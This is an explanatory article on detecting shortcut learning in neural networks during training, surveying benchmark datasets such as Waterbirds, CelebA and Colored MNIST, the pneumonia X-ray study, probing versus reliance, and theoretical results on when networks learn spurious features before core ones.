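# Detecting Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks During Training

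## Shortcut features and the problem of spotting them early

Shortcut learning occurs when a neural network solves its training task using a property that accompanies the right answer in the training data but does not define it. For example, a network trained to recognise cows may learn to recognise grass instead. It does well on cows in pastures but fails on a cow at the beach. People usually discover this after training, when they test the network on new pictures. Researchers working on early detection hope that the dependence on grass leaves some trace while the network is still learning, before any accuracy figure drops.

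### Training, cues and shortcuts

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. The network receives an image as a grid of pixel values and passes it through a series of layers, each of which transforms the previous layer's output. The last layer gives a score for every possible label. The values computed between the input and these scores are called activations. Before training, the parameters are either random or come from earlier training on another task.

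Training then repeats one small operation. The network labels a batch of examples, and a loss function condenses its errors into a single number, larger when the labels are worse. Calculus supplies the gradient of that number: for each parameter, how steeply the loss would rise if the parameter grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little in the opposite direction:

new parameter = old parameter − learning rate × gradient

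Each such move is a training step, and a full pass through the training data is an epoch. A checkpoint is a copy of all the parameters at one step. With a series of checkpoints, researchers can examine the network as it was at step 500 or step 5,000.

A cue is any property of the input that a network could use to predict the label, such as shape, texture or background. The loss depends only on whether the predicted labels are right, so gradient descent strengthens whichever cues lower it. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in their textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* that nothing in ordinary training stops a network from relying exclusively on the wrong cues. The core feature is the cue that defines the task and keeps predicting the label in new conditions, such as the cow itself when the task is to recognize cows. A spurious feature, such as the grass around the cow,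 goes with the label in the training data but not in general. It becomes a shortcut once the network relies on it, so whether a spurious feature is a shortcut depends on the network and can change during training.

The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same distinction. It also separates correlations that exist in the world (ducks spend more time on water than sparrows) from those that careless sampling creates, such as when only the duck photographs have a photographer's signature. Which feature is core depends on the task. If the aim were to classify habitats, the water would be the core feature and the duck the spurious one.

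A study of pneumonia detection shows how much a shortcut can contribute to a good score. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers scored networks by AUC, the chance that a random X-ray with pneumonia ranks above a random one without it. Random guessing scores 0.5. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone gave 0.861. A network trained on data from both hospitals scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. It scored only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within NIH, so a good part of the 0.931 probably came from telling the hospitals apart.

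That comparison alone does not rule out other explanations, because the patients and the labelling also differed between sites. Zech and colleagues therefore built training sets that differed only in how pneumonia was distributed between the two hospitals. When the rates were equal, AUC was 0.739 on the training hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, so that the hospital predicted pneumonia, AUC rose to 0.899 on the training hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. As is standard, the team stopped training when results on a held-out tuning set stopped improving. But the tuning set came from the same hospitals as the training set, so the stopping rule could not detect the problem.

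### The name and its roots in animal experiments

The term "shortcut learning" comes from Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), whose article *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* grouped together failures that different fields had studied under different names. Comparative psychologists call the same thing unintended cue learning. In the article's main example, rats seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls, despite having very poor colour vision, but they were actually smelling the paint. The ability disappeared once the experimenters controlled for odour. The source is a personal communication from the early 1990s, so the story illustrates the idea more than it supports it. An abstract from Matthias Bethge's group in Tübingen, *Unintended cue learning*, had already applied the psychologists' term to neural networks. A related and more famous example is Clever Hans,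 the horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was reading the questioner's face.

Geirhos and colleagues also mention the blocking effect from research on animal learning. Once an animal has learned to associate a light flash with food, it sometimes fails to learn a new cue that predicts the food equally well. If networks behave similarly, the first cue a network learns could keep it from learning others, so it makes sense to look for shortcuts early in training.

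In one demonstration, a small network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with this arrangement but dropped to random guessing when the positions changed. At least three rules fit the training images: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Testing the network on images with the same arrangement can't show which rule it has learned.

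### Why ordinary accuracy cannot settle the matter

Suppose a two-class task has 1,000 test images. The background agrees with the label in 950 of them (the majority group) and points to the wrong class in the other 50 (the minority group). The agreement rate, the share of examples in which the spurious feature points to the correct label, is 95%, and we assume it is the same in the training data. We can then compare a network that uses only the background with one that uses only the object and makes random errors 5% of the time.

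| Network | All 1,000 images | 950 majority images | 50 conflict images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background only | 950 correct (95%) | 950 correct (100%) | 0 correct (0%) |
| Object only, 5% random error | about 950 correct (95%) | about 902 correct (95%) | about 48 correct (95%) |

The left-hand column shows matched accuracy, which is accuracy on test data with the same link between cue and label as the training data. People normally watch this figure during training, but here it can't tell the two networks apart. Chance alone would move the object network's total by about seven images either way, so a small difference between the two wouldn't mean much. A network could shift from one rule to the other during training while its matched accuracy stayed at 95%. Conflict accuracy, in the right-hand column, separates the two networks completely. When a dataset has several groups, researchers often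 report worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the network does worst.

Real networks come close to the background-only row. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained a standard image network, ResNet50, on bird photographs with an agreement rate of 95%. When they stopped after a small number of epochs, average accuracy was 93.8% and worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. When they trained until the network fitted every training image, average accuracy was 97.3% and worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. Longer training raised the average by only 3.5 points but the worst group by 53, so someone tracking only the average would have missed most of the change.

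### The standard datasets

Those bird photographs are the Waterbirds dataset, which Sagawa and colleagues built for the purpose by cutting birds out of their original photographs and pasting them onto water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. The test set splits each kind of bird evenly between the two backgrounds so that the rare groups are large enough to measure, and the researchers reweight the average accuracy to match the group proportions in the training data. An "average accuracy" on Waterbirds is therefore close to matched accuracy only if it has been reweighted this way.

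How much a network relies on the background depends on the data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, varied the share of minority images in Waterbirds and trained a smaller network, ResNet18, on each version. Accuracy on waterbirds against land was 84% when the background carried no information, 46% when it matched the bird type in the usual 95% of images, and 22% when the training set had no minority images. Even the last network classified some conflict images correctly, so it had learned something about birds. Because reliance on the background is a matter of degree, an alarm for it needs a threshold.

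CelebA is a collection of celebrity photographs. In the usual version of the task, the label is hair colour, blond or dark, and the spurious feature is gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Sagawa and colleagues' ResNet50 reached 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. The photographs were not constructed for the task, so they are more realistic than the Waterbirds images. They are also harder to control, because hair, make-up and lighting vary with gender.

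*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) introduced Colored MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits coloured red or green. Each label gives whether the digit is low (0–4) or high (5–9), but a random 25% of the labels are flipped. In the setup that *Fishr* (2021) describes, colour agrees with the resulting label 90% of the time in one part of the training data, 80% in the other, and only 10% at test. A network that classifies every digit perfectly by shape scores 75% because of the flipped labels. A network that uses only colour scores higher on data matched to the training set but falls to 10% at test. The shortcut is therefore the better predictor on matched data, unlike in the 1,000-image example. Matched accuracy well above 75% reveals the shortcut, but only because the designers know the highest accuracy that digit shape alone allows, which nobody knows for a real task.

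Each image in Dominoes, also known as MNIST-CIFAR, joins a digit to a small photograph from CIFAR-10, and both halves predict the label. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), four kinds of network reached 100% accuracy from the digit half alone. Scrambling the photographs did not affect their outputs, although a network trained on only the photographs reached 95.4% accuracy. The paper attributes this to simplicity bias, a tendency to use the simpler of several predictive features. A ten-class version in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) always pairs digit *i* with photograph class *i*. The training data therefore has no minority group, and images in which the digit and photograph conflict have to come from outside it.

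These benchmarks remain in use, but they have weaknesses. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports results on a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels. It also changes which species make up the minority group, and the worst-group accuracy of one earlier training method then drops by about 34.7%. When worst-group accuracy depends on a few dozen training images, it can change for reasons unrelated to backgrounds.

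### A cue can be present without being in use

Reliance, or cue use, is how much the network's output changes when the cue changes and everything else stays fixed. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) measures this with images that lack the cue and that the network does not assign to the cue's class. It adds the cue, such as a hospital tag on an X-ray, and counts how many images switch to that class. It treats a network as reliant on the cue if more than 85% switch, and as normal if fewer than 10% do.

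Decodability is how well one can read the cue from the network's activations. Researchers usually measure it with a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict the cue from the activations.

A probe can detect the background in a network's activations even when the background doesn't affect the network's score. Suppose, as a simplification, that the last layer's activations are a list of numbers *h*, the score is a weighted sum *w · h*, and switching the background from land to water adds a fixed pattern *u* to *h*. The score then changes by *w · u*, so the background has no influence on it if *w · u* is zero. But a probe learns its own weights *v*, and any *v* for which *v · u* is large will detect the background easily. The loss pushes *w* towards good predictions but doesn't particularly push the network to remove *u* from *h*.

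*What shapes feature representations?* (Hermann and Lampinen, 2020) found that a probe could decode an object's colour perfectly from the upper convolutional layers of untrained networks. Random layers transform an image but preserve more of its information than one might expect. After the networks were trained on another feature, such as shape, the probe decoded colour less accurately but still above chance.

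In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense sentences so that tense could not help. Probes on these networks still distinguished past from present tense with 78% to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes on networks trained on ordinary sentences were about as accurate. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. With random starting vectors, probe accuracy fell to between 60% and 63%, still above guessing.

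*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) compared networks trained to detect fluid around the lungs. The patient's age could be predicted from each network's activations about equally well, to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, so a probe for age would not have distinguished the networks. However, their performance varied by an average of 1.6% per decade of patient age when they were trained on age-balanced data, and by 47% per decade when they were trained on data that tied age to the disease.

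If a network's output changes with the cue, the network must carry the cue somewhere, even if a simple probe misses it. Inferring reliance from decodability is less safe, because a network can carry a cue without using it. A cue that becomes more decodable during training can be a reason to look closer, but claiming that the network has learned a shortcut still requires testing whether it relies on the cue.

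### Early compared with what?

An early warning has to come before something. Lead time is the number of training steps between a measure's first reliable alarm and the moment when a stated accuracy test shows the problem:

lead time = step at which the accuracy test shows the problem − step of the first reliable alarm

The measured lead time depends heavily on the test used to reveal the problem. A measure might raise its alarm at step 2,000 of a 50,000-step run. If a test on conflict images already shows near-zero accuracy at step 500, the lead time is −1,500 steps, meaning the alarm came late. Matched accuracy stays at 95% throughout, so the lead time against that test is undefined. If the problem only surfaces when a hospital starts using the finished network, the lead time is at least 48,000 steps. Checkpoint spacing also limits precision, since an alarm cannot be dated more finely than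 the gap between two saved copies.

Matched accuracy may never reveal a shortcut. In the skin-cancer images that Le and colleagues used, coloured calibration patches appear in nearly half of the benign cases and in none of the malignant ones. A test set drawn the same way contains no malignant images with patches, so it has no conflict images on which the model could fail. The researchers had to create these by inserting patches into malignant images, and their ResNet50's worst-group accuracy was then 22%. Conflict accuracy revealed the shortcut as soon as they measured it, but they could measure it only because they already suspected the patches.

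The fair baseline for an early-warning measure depends on whether using it requires knowing the cue. If it does, the measure should have to beat conflict accuracy, because anyone who knows the cue can usually build conflict images and test them at every checkpoint. A measure that works without this knowledge can reasonably be compared with failure in use, since there may be no other baseline.

### Known cues, unknown cues and false alarms

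Researchers can test whether a network relies on a known cue, such as the hospital tag, but they first have to discover that the cue exists. The pneumonia study shows how easily people can miss one. Zech and colleagues found that a network could tell emergency-department scans from inpatient scans at Mount Sinai without error. They saw why only when they went through the images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one set of files was stored with inverted colours. Pneumonia was also more common among the inpatients, so a diagnostic network could have exploited the difference.

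Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanation methods, which try to show what a prediction rests on, help people notice that a network relies on a spurious cue. They asked 200 participants to rate, from 1 to 5, how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Among participants who knew nothing of the spurious cues, no method led them to clearly reject the networks that relied on one; the median rating was 3 with each method and 4 with no explanation. When participants knew about the cues, one of the three methods (concept activation, which tests for a concept that the user names in advance) lowered the median to 2. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion and argues that some explanation methods may detect unknown cues. Even so, success with a cue that the experimenter planted and then looked for is weak evidence that a method would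 find one nobody had thought of.

A false alarm is an alarm on a network that does not rely on the cue. If a probe raised an alarm whenever it could read colour, it would raise false alarms on Hermann and Lampinen's untrained networks. Adebayo and colleagues found a similar fault in attribution maps, which are meant to show which parts of an image drove a prediction. The maps often highlighted the hospital tag even for networks that ignored it. To count false alarms, a study needs to test networks that do not rely on the cue as well as networks that do.

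Poor accuracy on one group can also wrongly suggest a shortcut. Brown and colleagues examined a skin-condition classifier that encoded age strongly and whose performance on acne varied across ages by up to 53% per decade. Acne is much more common in the young, so the network could plausibly have been using age as a shortcut. To test this, they trained versions of the network that encoded age more or less strongly. The variation in performance did not change systematically, and they concluded that something other than a shortcut probably caused it.

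## Theory: when a network learns the shortcut first

Shortcut learning is easiest to detect early in training if the network learns the shortcut some time before the core feature. If it learns both together, its early checkpoints may show nothing unusual. Theorists have proved that a separate shortcut phase exists in several simplified settings, but researchers have also built tasks without one.

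Most of this work starts from simplicity bias, and in particular from the tendency of gradient descent to fit simple functions before more complicated ones. Wei Hu and colleagues proved in 2020 that, early in training, a wide two-layer network gives nearly the same outputs as a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. The match lasts for roughly (*d* log *d*)/η steps, where *d* is the number of input values and η is the learning rate. During that time the network can use only what a weighted sum can pick up. Blue water across the bottom of a photograph shifts such a sum directly, but the shape of a bird has a much less direct effect because the bird could be anywhere in the picture.

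### Size and correlation in the first steps

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, used the linear approximation to calculate how fast a network learns each feature. In their model, every example is the sum of a core vector, a spurious vector and random noise. Each class has its own core vector, while the spurious vectors, such as colours, occur in both classes. All these vectors are at right angles to each other.

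At the start of training the network's outputs are close to zero, so its error on each example is about equal to the label, +1 or −1. A gradient step therefore adds a small multiple of label × input, averaged over the examples, to the weights of the linear model. Examples of class +1 that contain a given colour push the weight on that colour up, and examples of class −1 that contain it push the weight down. What remains depends on the difference between the two counts. A feature's size enters twice, once in the push on the weights and once when the model multiplies the weights by the input. Theorem 4.1 accordingly gives these contributions to the output after *t* steps, up to small error terms:

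core contribution ≈ *g* · *t* · (core size)² · *n*(class) / *n*

spurious contribution ≈ *g* · *t* · (spurious size)² · [*n*(feature in this class) − *n*(feature in the other class)] / *n*

Here *n* is the number of training examples, and *g* collects constants that both lines share, such as the learning rate.

Suppose there are 500 examples per class, and a spurious feature appears in 450 examples of one class and 50 of the other. The core feature's squared size is multiplied by 500/1,000 = 0.5 and the spurious feature's by (450 − 50)/1,000 = 0.4. If the two features are equally large, the core feature grows faster. The spurious feature grows faster only if its squared size is more than 500/400 = 1.25 times the core feature's, which means its vector must be more than about 12% longer.

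For two balanced classes and an agreement rate *p*, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/(2*p* − 1). This is above 1 for any *p* below 100%, so even a strongly correlated shortcut gets ahead in this phase only if it is also larger in the input.

The network's outputs can show the spurious feature even when it is not ahead. Let both features have size 1, and let a second colour mirror the first, with 50 examples in the first class and 450 in the other. Leaving out noise and the common factor *g* · *t*, a majority example of class +1 scores 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 and a minority example scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. Both scores are positive, so the network labels both examples correctly, but the scores are 0.8 apart. Yang and colleagues prove in Corollary 4.2 that the outputs nearly separate the groups when this gap is large enough relative to the noise, and their SPARE algorithm looks for the resulting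 clusters. If the squared size of the colours rises above 1.25, the minority score turns negative and the network misclassifies those examples.

### When noise matters more than size

After enough steps, the approximate linear model reaches its best fit. A feature's size then matters less, since a large weight can make up for a small feature. The noise-to-signal ratio, which is the spread of the noise along a feature divided by the feature's size, matters more. The best fit gives more weight to the feature with the lower ratio, much as the best weighted average of two thermometer readings gives more weight to the more precise thermometer. If water looks much the same in every photograph while waterbirds differ in species and pose, the water is the more precise cue.

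Theorem 4.3 puts a ceiling on the core feature's contribution at this point, for an example in the majority group:

core contribution ≤ √2 × (spurious noise-to-signal ratio) / (core noise-to-signal ratio) + small terms

The labels are ±1, so a contribution near 1 would be enough to produce the label. If the ratio is 0.05 for the background and 0.5 for the bird, the bird contributes at most about 0.14. If the ratios are equal, the limit is 1.41, so the bird could still contribute enough to produce the label.

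The theorem also requires the minority's size to grow no faster than *n* to some power below 1, so its share must shrink towards zero as the dataset grows. A minority fixed at 5% does not satisfy this. The condition makes sense because only minority examples favour one cue over the other. The proofs of both theorems also assume that the linear approximation still works when the network receives a single feature on its own, which never happens in training. Yang and colleagues checked this assumption for a two-layer network on coloured digits, and the separation result does not need it.

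The behaviour also appears in networks that the proofs don't cover. Yang and colleagues trained LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on a five-class version of Colored MNIST with an agreement rate of 99.5%. Until epoch 2, its output on the majority group depended almost entirely on colour. On Waterbirds, a network's output hardly changed when it received only the background, but changed a lot when it received only the bird.

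They argue, without a full proof, that the network then keeps depending on the shortcut, because the shortcut already gives nearly zero loss on the majority and the network can memorise the few remaining examples. Consistent with this, standard training ended with 0% worst-group accuracy on their coloured digits. On Waterbirds, where the correlation is weaker, it ended with 62.6%, so the dependence there was far from complete.

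### A core feature that no weighted sum can find

A linear approximation cannot describe how a network learns a core feature that only a nonlinear function can capture. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses such a case without a linear approximation. Every input is a list of *d* numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is the XOR ("exclusive or") of the first two, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Neither number alone gives any information about the label. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label with probability *p* (the paper's λ is the minority share, 1 − *p*). The remaining numbers are noise.

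The network has two layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies the outcome by an output weight. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual batch-by-batch training method, adjusts both layers together. Every batch contains new examples, so the network cannot memorise them. LaBonte and Muthukumar tracked each neuron's weight on the shortcut and its weight on the combination of the first two inputs that XOR needs.

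Training goes through these phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. In every neuron, the shortcut weight takes on the same sign as the output weight.
- **Phase Ib** lasts on the order of (log log *d*)/η steps. The shortcut weight grows exponentially and comes to dominate all others. By the end, the network's answer matches the shortcut on nearly every input.
- **Phase II** takes up most of the run. The shortcut weight grows more and more slowly, and the XOR weight stays small.

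In Phase I, nothing slows the XOR weight's growth. Both weights grow by a similar percentage per step, but the shortcut weight has a large head start because the third input correlates with the label by itself, so the gradient acts on it immediately. The first two inputs don't individually correlate with the label, so the XOR weight has to grow from small random values. The additive part of its update is smaller than the shortcut weight's by a factor of about √*d*, ignoring logarithms.

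Suppression begins in Phase II and comes from the loss function. Under the logistic loss, an example's influence on the gradient is proportional to 1 minus the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Majority examples make up nearly all of the data, and once the shortcut makes the network confident on them, they have almost no influence on the gradient.

By Theorem 3.2, with high probability, majority accuracy at the end of training is at least 1 − *d*^(−C) and minority accuracy is at most *d*^(−C) for a constant C, so they tend to 1 and 0 as *d* grows. Without the shortcut, the same training budget would have been about enough to learn XOR.

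This result holds only for an extreme correlation, with a minority share far below 1/log *d*, a condition that Phase II needs but Phase I does not. At a fixed agreement rate, the shortcut weight stops growing once the network's confidence in the shortcut reaches *p*, because the losses on minority examples then balance the gains on the majority. Any overshoot makes the weight shrink, which weakens the suppression of XOR. In simulations with 100 inputs, the shortcut stayed dominant at an agreement rate of 90%. With a weaker correlation, several neurons picked up XOR around step 500, and with the weakest correlations the network eventually classified both groups correctly.

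LaBonte and Muthukumar also worked out an idealised version with one neuron, in which the XOR weight always overtakes the shortcut eventually. The time this takes is proportional to

log(√*s* / *w*) / [2*p*(1 − *p*)*s*], where *s* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) and *w* is the XOR weight at the start.

With *w* = 0.01, the crossing happens four to five times later at an agreement rate of 99% than at 90%, and about 32 times later at 99.9% than at 90%. The simplified equations suggest that a shortcut phase can be very long without being permanent, so whether a training run gets past it depends on when the run stops.

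### How a learned shortcut slows the core feature

Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, had already studied a broader family of such tasks. Their inputs are also lists of +1s and −1s, and the core feature and the shortcut are functions of separate parts of the list. One family of functions is parities. A parity of degree *k* multiplies *k* of the inputs together, so XOR is, up to sign, a parity of degree 2. Finding a parity by gradient descent becomes exponentially harder as the degree rises, which lets the researchers set the difficulty of each feature separately. (Their λ is the agreement rate *p*.)

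They compared the gradients at the very start of training. For a shortcut of degree *s* and a core feature of degree *c*, among *n* inputs in total, the gradient favours the shortcut by a factor on the order of (2*p* − 1) · *n*^((*c* − *s*)/2). The discount 2*p* − 1 is the same as in Yang and colleagues' theorem. When the degrees are equal, it makes the shortcut's gradient slightly smaller than the core feature's. When the shortcut's degree is lower by two, its advantage is proportional to *n*.

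Once the network has learned the shortcut, the core feature's gradient becomes smaller. At an agreement rate of 0.9, a network that uses only the shortcut does best by giving the shortcut's label a probability of 0.9. Its error is then 0.1 on majority examples (90% of the data) and 0.9 on minority examples (the other 10%). The average gradient towards the core feature is therefore 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. A network that had learned nothing would have an error of 0.5 on every example, so the gradient is 0.18/0.5 = 0.36 of what it would be without the shortcut. For an agreement rate *p*, the factor is 4*p*(1 − *p*).

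The table sets this factor beside the size threshold from Yang and colleagues' theorem.

| Agreement rate | Squared size at which the shortcut outgrows the core feature (core = 1) | Core gradient after the network has learned the shortcut (no shortcut = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5.00 | 0.96 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 1.25 | 0.36 |
| 95% | 1.11 | 0.19 |
| 99% | 1.02 | 0.04 |

As the correlation rises from 90% to 99%, the size requirement hardly changes, but the core gradient falls ninefold. The increase therefore has little effect on which feature the network learns first and mainly prolongs how long the network depends on the shortcut.

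Qiu and colleagues' experiments broadly agree. They trained two-layer networks with 100 neurons on a stream of new data and counted the epochs until the networks had almost fully learned the core feature. The count changed little for agreement rates up to about 0.8, then rose steeply. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut nearly as complex as the core feature caused some delay. At an agreement rate of 0.99, the networks still eventually learned the core parity perfectly. With a limited dataset, however, many networks stopped improving after learning little of the core feature. The optimistic results about recovery therefore depend on a steady supply of new minority examples.

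The factor 4*p*(1 − *p*) applies only to the start of core learning, because its derivation assumes that one part of the network has learned the shortcut as well as possible while the rest still outputs almost nothing. It doesn't give the total delay. The proof that the network learns the shortcut parity first also assumes that the layers are trained one after the other, unlike in ordinary training.

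### Shortcuts that remain after the core feature arrives

In the parity experiments, different neurons learned the shortcut and the core feature. Some concentrated on the shortcut's inputs early on and stayed that way, while others slowly developed large weights on the core inputs. At high agreement rates, the shortcut remained decodable and the output layer kept using it long after the network had learned the core feature. At an agreement rate of about 0.6, the shortcut faded.

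Even after a network learns the core feature, keeping some of the shortcut lowers its average loss. Suppose that the core neurons add a score *a* towards the correct label, and that the shortcut neurons add a score *b* towards whichever label the shortcut points to. Majority examples then score *a* + *b* and minority examples *a* − *b*. Qiu and colleagues write the average loss in terms of *a* and *b*. With an agreement rate of 0.9 and no core learning (*a* = 0), the loss is lowest at *b* = log 9 ≈ 2.2. If we solve the same formula for ever larger values of *a*, the best *b* falls towards half of that, about 1.1, but no lower. At an agreement rate of 0.6, it falls from 0.4 to 0.2.

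A network with *a* = 5 and *b* = 1.1 classifies every minority example correctly, so its conflict accuracy is perfect. But reversing the shortcut changes its score by 2.2, so it still relies on the shortcut. A measure that reacts to any reliance would flag this network even though it makes no mistakes. That warning could be useful if the core feature later becomes harder to see, for example in blurred images.

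### Tasks without a separate shortcut phase

Staircases, the other family of functions in Qiu and colleagues' work, show that networks don't always learn the shortcut first. A staircase adds up *x*₁, *x*₁*x*₂, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ and so on, and the feature is +1 if the sum is zero or more and −1 otherwise. Even a high-degree staircase has an easy first step, because the network can start with *x*₁, which is useful by itself, and then build up the longer products one input at a time.

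One experiment paired a shortcut staircase of degree 7 with a core staircase of degree 14, at an agreement rate of 0.9. The network learned both at once, without the early spike in shortcut use seen with parities. By the paper's formulas, the first input of the shortcut has a correlation of 0.25 with the label, and the first input of the core feature has a correlation of 0.21, so gradient descent starts with a nearly equal signal for each. With parities of degree 2 or more, no single input correlates with the label. Methods that use an early checkpoint to pick out minority examples did poorly on the staircase data.

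It is unclear which family real tasks resemble. Qiu and colleagues consider staircases closer to real data, because the learning curves look more like those on real data and because real features also tend to build on simpler ones. They also found that the usual benchmarks pair a very easy shortcut with a much harder core feature, so results on them probably make early detection look easier than it would be with a subtler shortcut.

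Whether there is a distinct phase can also depend on how widely the data vary. In *Bias in Motion* (2024), Jain, Nobahari and colleagues solved the training of a linear classifier exactly, in the limit of very many input values. Their data form two clusters, one with mostly positive labels and the other with mostly negative labels, so cluster membership is a good but imperfect shortcut. The true rule divides the examples along a different direction, and a linear classifier can learn it.

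The classifier aligns with the direction between the clusters on a timescale of 1/[η(*v* + Δ)], and with the true rule on a timescale of 1/(ηΔ). Here *v* is the squared distance of the cluster centres from the origin, suitably scaled, and Δ is the variance within each cluster. The second timescale is 1 + *v*/Δ times the first. In the paper's main example, *v* is 16, Δ is 0.1, and the shortcut classifies 90% of examples correctly. The second timescale is then 161 times the first, and the classifier aligns almost completely with the shortcut before it starts to align with the true rule. If *v* equalled Δ, the second timescale would be only twice the first, and the two phases would overlap.

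Both features in this model are linear, so neither is more complex. The classifier learns the shortcut first because the shortcut is large, as in Yang and colleagues' first phase. However, it later loses most of its alignment with the shortcut, whereas Qiu and colleagues' networks kept theirs. This is probably because a linear classifier has a single set of weights and cannot reserve some neurons for the shortcut.

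Groups can also differ in accuracy without any shortcut, as with the acne classifier, and Jain and colleagues show that such a gap can reverse during training. They placed both clusters at the same centre, which removes the shortcut, and gave each a slightly different true rule. The classifier at first did better on the group with the larger variance. Later it did better on the group with the larger product of population share and standard deviation, which can be a different group. When the centres also differ, the favoured group can change twice during training. Two-layer networks with 200 hidden neurons showed both a single and a double switch on rotated handwritten digits, where brightness stood in for variance. Low accuracy on one group at a single checkpoint could therefore be a temporary effect of brightness.

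### An evolutionary model and its assumptions

*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) uses a model of how strategies spread through a population to study how the balance between the two features changes after training starts. It treats each training example as a player whose strategy is the part of the network that its gradient mainly strengthens, either the core part or the shortcut part. The payoff is the drop in the example's loss. Strategies with higher payoffs spread, and a few examples switch at random.

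In this model, all examples eventually adopt the shortcut strategy if every step uses the whole training set (Theorem 11), but the core strategy if training uses small random batches (Theorem 12). This is because a single example with the core strategy has almost no effect on the average update among 1,000 examples, so it gains little from that update. In a batch of two, it accounts for half of the update and gets a much higher payoff. Under certain conditions, random noise in the data increases the shortcut's final advantage, and noise from batching reduces it (Theorem 13).

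The game's results depend heavily on its assumptions that the core and shortcut parts of the network already exist and do not overlap, and that the two strategies have equal strength and fixed angles to the updates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the game does not exactly match real mini-batch training, because they divide up an "effective" number of examples instead of the actual ones. In their simulation of the equations, the shortcut part starts at a strength of 0.4 and the core part at 0.02. The game therefore assumes an early shortcut phase and cannot be evidence that one occurs.

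Small batches can't be a general cure either. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trains on random batches, but its minority accuracy ends near zero. The two results are compatible because Li and colleagues' theorem concerns the limit of endless training, while LaBonte and Muthukumar use large batches, an extreme correlation and, as in any real training, a finite run.

The experiments give some support to the claim about batch size. On Colored MNIST with an agreement rate of 90%, smaller batches reduced a measure of shortcut bias that compares pairs of images in which colour and digit class conflict. Li and colleagues also cite test accuracies of 98.06% for batches of 128 and 97.10% for full-batch training. Those are matched accuracies, so they don't show which network relies less on colour.

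Their most useful evidence about the early phase comes from the data. They argue that networks first pick up the directions in which the inputs vary most, and they found that colour explains 25.43% of the pixel variance and digit class explains 16.61%. The real difference is probably much larger, because digit class is correlated with colour. At this agreement rate, the average colours of the two digit classes differ by 0.8 times the full difference between red and green, so digit class would seem to explain about 0.8² × 25.43% = 16.3% of the variance even if the digits' shapes contributed nothing. Nearly all of its 16.61% could therefore be due to colour. By Yang and colleagues' size condition, Colored MNIST is a very easy case for an early shortcut.

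### The conditions for an early phase, and how early it is

| Setting | Separate shortcut phase | No clear separate phase |
|---|---|---|
| Core and spurious vectors (Yang and colleagues) | The shortcut is large enough to pass the size threshold, or much less noisy with a tiny minority group | The features are similar in size and noise |
| XOR with a one-input shortcut (LaBonte and Muthukumar) | At any fixed agreement rate above 50%, if there are many inputs | Learning overlaps briefly in Phase Ia, and again later if the minority is not tiny |
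| Parities (Qiu and colleagues) | The shortcut has a clearly lower degree and a high agreement rate | The degrees are similar |
| Staircases (Qiu and colleagues) | Not at the degrees tested | Both features have equally easy first steps |
| Two clusters (Jain and colleagues) | The clusters are far apart relative to their spread | The clusters are close together or widely spread |

Even where the phase exists, detecting it gives little advance warning to someone who already has conflict examples. In Yang and colleagues' first phase, all scores grow in proportion to the number of steps, so whether the network misclassifies the minority is settled almost at once. In the XOR model, conflict accuracy is close to zero by the end of Phase Ib. Even a measure that flagged the shortcut at the first step could be ahead of conflict accuracy by at most the length of Phase I, which becomes a vanishing fraction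 of the run as the number of inputs grows.

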